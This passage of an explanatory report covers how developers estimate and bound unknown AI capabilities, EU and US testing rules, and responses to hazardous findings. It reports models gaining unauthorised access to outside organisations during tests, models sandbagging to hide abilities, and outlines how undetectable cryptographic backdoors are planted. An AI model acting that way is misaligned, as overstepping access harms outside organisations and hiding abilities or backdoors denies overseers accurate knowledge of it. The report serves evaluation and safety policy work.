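The estimates also depend on what counts as one kind of ability. Suppose the 60 abilities seen once in the earlier example are 30 pairs of near-identical skills, such as writing limericks about cats and writing limericks about dogs. If the developer merges each pair, no kind has appeared only once, and the estimated chance of finding something new falls from 6% to zero without any further testing. Splitting the categories more finely has the opposite effect, and if every conversation counts as its own kind, the search will never come any closer to completion.

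In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked language models 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia, and merged different names for the same theorem. GPT-4o named 702 theorems. A refined version of the Good–Turing estimator predicted that the model would name 1,189 with about 100 times as many requests, so the 702 were 59% of the predicted total. When the researchers also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results, that share fell to 40%.

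The method predicted new answers to the same prompt well. When the researchers held back part of the data, their estimates of how many new theorems it contained were close to the actual number. Yet their estimated total was only 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It is unlikely that the small model could name more than six times as many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably just gave more predictable lists. This kind of estimate shows what repeating one prompt will produce, which can be far less than the model could produce with other prompts.

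Theorems are also unusually easy to count, because they have names. Li and colleagues note that proof techniques would be much harder to count, since software struggles to identify which ones a proof uses, and a complicated proof may combine several. Most capabilities are more like proof techniques in this respect.

#### The limits of the searcher

Böhme warns that "all statistical claims will hold only over AFL's search space". Similarly, when a program or person invents the tests, the claims hold only over the tests they might invent. A scientist model that only asks for chess moves in conversation could run for years without discovering that the model under test plays well from game records. As its ideas ran out, *f*₁/*n* would fall towards zero and the search would look complete. A low value may therefore mean that there are no more capabilities to find, or only that the searcher can't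 think of new tests.

The judge limits a search in a similar way. If it cannot recognise a correct proof, it records a successful attempt as a failure. Liam Price's Erdős proof, which experts had to decipher, could easily have been missed this way.

A judge that is too generous causes a different error. Its false hits are likely to be scattered, so many of them will appear among the kinds seen once. If 30 of the 60 kinds seen once in the earlier example were false hits, removing them would lower the estimated chance of finding something new from 6% to 3%, and the estimated total from 460 to 385. Both formulas depend heavily on those 60, so checking them by hand is probably the easiest way to improve the estimates.

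Using several scientist models, human testers and real conversations widens the range of capabilities the search can find. The developer should calculate the estimates separately for each source before combining them. If human testers keep finding new capabilities after the scientist models have stopped, the models' low *f*₁/*n* meant only that those models were unlikely to find more.

### Limits in principle

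More money and better judges would reduce many of these errors, but some limits would remain. The first is that the set of tasks has no natural boundary, so data from a search can set an upper limit on how often new kinds will turn up but not on how many there are. In the example, a 6% chance of finding something new is compatible with 60 missing kinds or 60 million, because any number of extremely rare kinds can together make up that 6%. Liyanage and colleagues attribute this argument to Chao, who therefore proposed a minimum for the number of kinds but no maximum.

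#### Undecidability

Some people appeal to a result from theoretical computer science to suggest, by analogy, that nobody could ever establish what an AI model can do. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Many other questions about programs are undecidable for the same reason, including whether any input can make a program reach a given line of code.

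A language model with fixed weights, a maximum input length and a maximum reply length has a finite number of possible inputs and replies, so in principle someone could check them all. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, including ones with unlimited memory and time, but it does not rule out proofs about one particular program.

In practice there are far too many inputs to test them all, even among those only ten tokens long. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which, unlike undecidability, can sometimes be reduced by clever methods. Undecidability becomes relevant when a model can run code and store unlimited notes outside itself, since the combined system could then carry out any computation. Even then, limits on time and memory, which every real user has, make the question finite again.

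Estimates can be useful even when a question is undecidable. Liyanage and colleagues studied a question that is undecidable in general, but their estimates were accurate when the search was nearly complete.

#### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and can trigger with a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

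Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. It works as follows:

1. The trainer builds an ordinary model and adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest.
2. If there is no valid signature, the model behaves exactly as before.
3. If there is one, the model gives whatever output the trainer chose.
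4. The trainer can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge one to see the hidden behaviour.

If a backdoor could be triggered only by a 128-bit code, testing random inputs would almost certainly miss it. A billion guesses a second for a billion years would cover roughly one ten-trillionth of the possible codes. Even a very long record of clean tests would therefore be almost no evidence that the model has no such backdoor.

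This construction works on any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can just give the model inputs and see its outputs. Someone who can inspect the model's insides might notice the extra component. The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It works only for certain training methods that start from randomly chosen features, because the trainer tampers with the random choices. The proof does not cover the way companies train large language models.

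This result is less alarming for unintended capabilities. The backdoors are undetectable because someone designed them around a secret key, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic mechanism like that by accident. People found most of the unexpected abilities described earlier by changing a prompt in fairly simple ways. The proof matters more to someone who receives a model from a developer they do not trust, or to a developer who suspects that an insider has tampered with a model.

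A backdoor that testers fail to find may still be removable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without first detecting them. Similarly, research on sandbagging found that a little fine-tuning restored hidden abilities that testers had missed.

### What a developer can bound

A developer can make a much stronger claim about one specific hazard than about everything a model might do. The claim has to specify the task, what counts as success, who is trying and how much effort they put in. For example, a developer might want to show that a person with a chemistry degree, two weeks and $1,000 of computing time on the public interface has less than a 5% chance of completing a particular task.

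To support this, the developer could recruit 60 people who fit the description and give each of them the two weeks and the $1,000. For a dangerous task, they would work on a harmless substitute of similar difficulty. If none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the chance that such a person would succeed. The sample size is 60 even if each person tries 500 prompts, because one person's attempts are not independent. Someone who misunderstands the task, for example, will probably fail every time. The limit is per person, so if 1,000 such people tried, it would allow about 50 successes.

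Testing one hazard with sixty volunteers for two weeks is expensive. It is cheaper to give a few experts more help than the stated user would have, including a version of the model that does not refuse and copies fine-tuned on the task. If the experts fail, people with less skill and fewer resources will probably fail too. This conclusion relies on judgement and doesn't produce a percentage, but it may be more convincing than a precise limit based on weak attempts.

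Setting limits for many hazards raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. If a developer sets a separate 95% confidence limit for each of 20 hazards, and the errors are independent, that chance could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the developer needs about 99.75% confidence in each. The rule of three's limit of 3/*n* then becomes about 6/*n*, so each hazard needs twice as many tests to reach the same limit.

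The developer can also test the search by planting known abilities in copies of the model and asking a separate team to find them. Suppose the developer plants ten abilities and the team finds them all. If the team misses each planted ability with probability *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^10, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 26%. A perfect score on ten planted abilities is therefore compatible with a long-run miss rate of about a quarter. To lower this upper limit on the miss rate to 5%, the team would have to find about 60 out of 60, and even then the limit would apply only to planted abilities.

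These limits apply only to the model version, tools and effort that the developer tested. If $1,000 buys ten times as much computing next year, the old result will no longer cover a user who spends that much. No comparable limit exists for capabilities that nobody has named. For those, the developer can report only what the search tried, who or what judged the results, and how often the search was still finding something new when it stopped.

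## What do developers and rules require, and what follows a hazardous finding?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to evaluate them and to reduce any "systemic" risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from such models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers can meet this duty. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

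### What the European code requires

Measure 3.2 of the code requires evaluations to include open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is meant to improve developers' understanding of each risk they have already identified, so the duty is narrower than a general search for unknown capabilities. A developer who freely explores what a model can do in virology is doing what the measure requires, and probably doesn't have to search across law, music and invented languages as well.

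Every developer that follows the code must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. Measure 2.1 requires them to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which are systemic. They draw on evidence such as past incidents, near misses and monitoring of released models. Most of this is desk work. Listing risks would not have revealed Claude Opus 4.7's ability to name the author of unpublished text unless somebody had already tested for it or reported it. A developer that knew about the ability would have to think about it, because the code gives privacy as an example of what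 to consider.

The code also lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, from hacking to controlling physical systems. A developer could use the list much as drug companies use a safety panel, but it would have the same weakness with unfamiliar hazards. Samwald and colleagues do make clear that the list is incomplete.

Appendix 3 of the code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. These methods are meant to reduce the chance that a model underperforms in tests, either because the testers made too little effort or because the model is sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have. The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer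 cannot excuse weak tests by showing that its competitors' are equally weak.

It is less clear how much effort is enough. In discussing how to protect a model's weights from theft, Samwald and colleagues describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They give no such figures for the people whose elicitation skills testers must match. A developer could use the same figures for elicitation, but would then have to spend far more than the $32,700 estimated earlier for a month-long screen.

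The code is more specific about working conditions. Testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 working days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and cannot find any. The developer's report to regulators must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the developer from picking only flattering samples, but five are far too few to reveal a rare success.

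A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant light benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk, and foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. A model with an unintended capability could easily meet all of these conditions, since by definition the developer did not anticipate the capability and may have no benchmark for it. The exemption saves effort on minor updates, but a developer that uses it should still run a brief open-ended comparison between the two models.

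### Who is bound, and who checks

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on its list of signatories. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer such models in the EU, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

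These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into line, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and access to models for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

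The office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff to do this, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and people who work with AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

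The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

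Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened either by 6 December. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, while some legal experts doubt that the law reaches that far. If the Commission prevails, a developer could be liable for how it tests a model as well as for what it releases.

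### State laws in the United States

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), are that the largest developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Summaries of the risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest published by the news organisation CalMatters. The law also protects whistleblowers.

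New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In New York, AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a large company faces far smaller fines there than in the EU. The Illinois law starts in 2027.

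These laws mostly leave the choice of tests to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach for California, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that governments need evidence before they write stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

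That is a reasonable case for flexibility, but flexibility gives developers little incentive to search thoroughly. A company that does will find more hazards to disclose than one that runs a few familiar benchmarks, so it may look more dangerous. Europe's elicitation standard reduces this problem because a developer that barely searches is breaking its commitments. Even there, nobody has set a minimum for open-ended testing. Regulators could ask each developer how many varied tests it ran and how often the last few hundred still revealed something new, which would make a superficial search easier to spot.

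### What companies do in practice

Signing the code does not guarantee thorough testing. For example, the Future of Life Institute's comparison recorded no elicitation methods for xAI, although xAI had signed the safety chapter. The comparison covered models from 2025, before the AI Office had enforcement powers, so practice may have improved. Companies may also do more testing than they publish.

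In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

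METR's reasoning makes unknown capabilities more important. If a model is safe mostly because it cannot do much damage, a false negative in a capability test weakens the whole argument for its safety. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that the company left out of the published report.

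Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

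Embedded evaluators can look at failed tests, internal versions and staff discussions that never appear in a public report. Their chance of finding unknown capabilities will depend on the agreed scope. An evaluator whose job is to check a company's claims about one risk has little reason to test for capabilities nobody has mentioned. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, because examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while these evaluators are invited by the company.

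The European code gives outside evaluators some protection after release as well. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 working days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

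### After a hazardous finding

If an open-ended search suggests that a model can give a beginner useful help with a dangerous biological procedure, the developer should first find out whether this is true, involving as few people as possible. It should also stop the automated search in that area and move the records to restricted storage. Stopping the search is especially important with a method like Automated Capability Discovery, because one hazardous success could lead the software to generate dozens of variations.

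A small group that includes a biologist can then check the result. They need to know whether the model's help is correct, how often it succeeds, whether a beginner could get the same help from a textbook or an older model, and how much elicitation it takes. A capability that appears with a plain prompt is more urgent than one that appears only after fine-tuning a model whose weights the developer keeps private. Where possible, the group should test the model on a harmless procedure of similar difficulty and stop once they have enough evidence for a decision. Complete working instructions would add little to that decision and would be dangerous if they leaked.

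The next step is to tell people who can reduce the harm. This works best for software flaws, because the software's makers can repair them. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some makers time to start repairs. In biology there may be nothing to repair, and the most useful contacts are probably government specialists and companies that sell the materials an attacker would need. The developer has to keep the group small, because a warning sent to several hundred organisations would be hard to keep secret.

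A finding from a test is probably not a "serious incident" under the European code if nobody has been harmed, so the fastest reporting deadlines would not apply. But the finding still belongs in the safety report that a signatory must send to the AI Office before release. If the model is already on the market, the finding may require the developer to repeat its full risk assessment.

The code also allows signatories to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements in the model's abilities after testing. Otherwise they must take whatever steps are necessary, such as restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model. They must also add safeguards and then assess the risk again. Each developer makes the decision using its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office.

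Restricting access is usually the quickest response for a model that the developer hosts. The developer can limit the model to vetted users, block certain requests, or keep the weights private while monitoring its use. None of this helps once the weights are public. Filters and refusals also leave the capability in place, so their value depends on how well they withstand attempts to get around them.

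#### Removing the training material

A more lasting response is to remove the dangerous material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

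| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth. The effect could be even smaller against an attacker who can try more than once. If each attempt has an 81% chance of success, and attempts are independent, the released model would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Most of the model's hacking skill probably comes from its general ability to write and understand code, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

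One test is not enough to measure how much harm the removal prevented. The removal may have taken away rare knowledge that matters in real attacks but seldom comes up in the test. A better measure would be how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the lost performance. This is especially relevant because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model on the missing material. Removal may work better for hazards that depend on specialised facts, such as some in biology, than for hacking, which draws on a skill the developer wants the model to have.

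Removing data is also slow. If the finding comes just before release, the developer may have to repeat months of training. The developer could instead try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, but this may only hide the ability.

Delaying a release gives the developer time for any of these measures. It achieves much less if nobody uses the time, or if a competitor is about to release a model with the same capability. A developer that delays should therefore decide what must happen before release. For example, it might wait until certain software has been repaired, or until outside experts have tried and failed to get past the new safeguards.

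### Does searching create the hazard?

Some people object that a search for dangerous capabilities can produce the danger it is meant to prevent. A successful search leaves behind prompts that elicit the capability, records of harmful answers and perhaps a copy of the model fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. Someone could steal or leak these. Testers can also create a hazard themselves if fine-tuning teaches the model a dangerous skill it did not have. Even a short public announcement of the finding may help an attacker, because knowing that a model can do something makes it easier to justify the effort of finding out how.

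The incidents the AI Office is looking into make this objection harder to dismiss, because the models reached real organisations during tests, before any outsider had misused them. Tests of hacking ability need a model that tries hard to break into systems, and if the barriers around the test fail, it may break into a real organisation's.

The usual reply is that users will search anyway. Users found the authorship skill in Claude Opus 4.7 within days, and some users want to cause harm. A developer that doesn't look will probably learn about a capability later than the people who exploit it.

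This reply is convincing for some capabilities and weak for others. Suppose a hazardous capability exists, and *q* is the chance that a malicious outsider would find it without the developer's help. Let *m* be the share of the harm that would remain if the developer had found it first and prepared, and *r* the chance that the search itself releases the hazard. If a release from the search would do as much harm as an outsider's discovery, searching reduces the expected harm when

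*r* < *q* × (1 − *m*)

If *q* is 30% and preparation would halve the harm, the search is worthwhile as long as its own risk is below 15%, which a competent developer should be able to manage. But if the capability appears only after fine-tuning and the developer never releases the weights, *q* might be 1%. The search's risk must then be below 0.5%, a strict limit for a project that deliberately builds a more dangerous copy of the model.

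Nobody can measure these numbers well, but the formula helps show which searches need the most care. Trying many plain prompts on a model that millions of people will soon use adds little risk, because those people will try similar prompts. Fine-tuning a private model to design pathogens adds much more risk, and a developer should do it only if the result could change a decision. The developer can lower *r* by cutting test systems off from the internet, using harmless substitutes and deleting fine-tuned copies when the work is finished.

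Publishing the weights raises *q*, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model too, and it leaves the developer less able to respond after release. Developers therefore have the most reason to search thoroughly before release, including by fine-tuning, when they intend to publish the weights.
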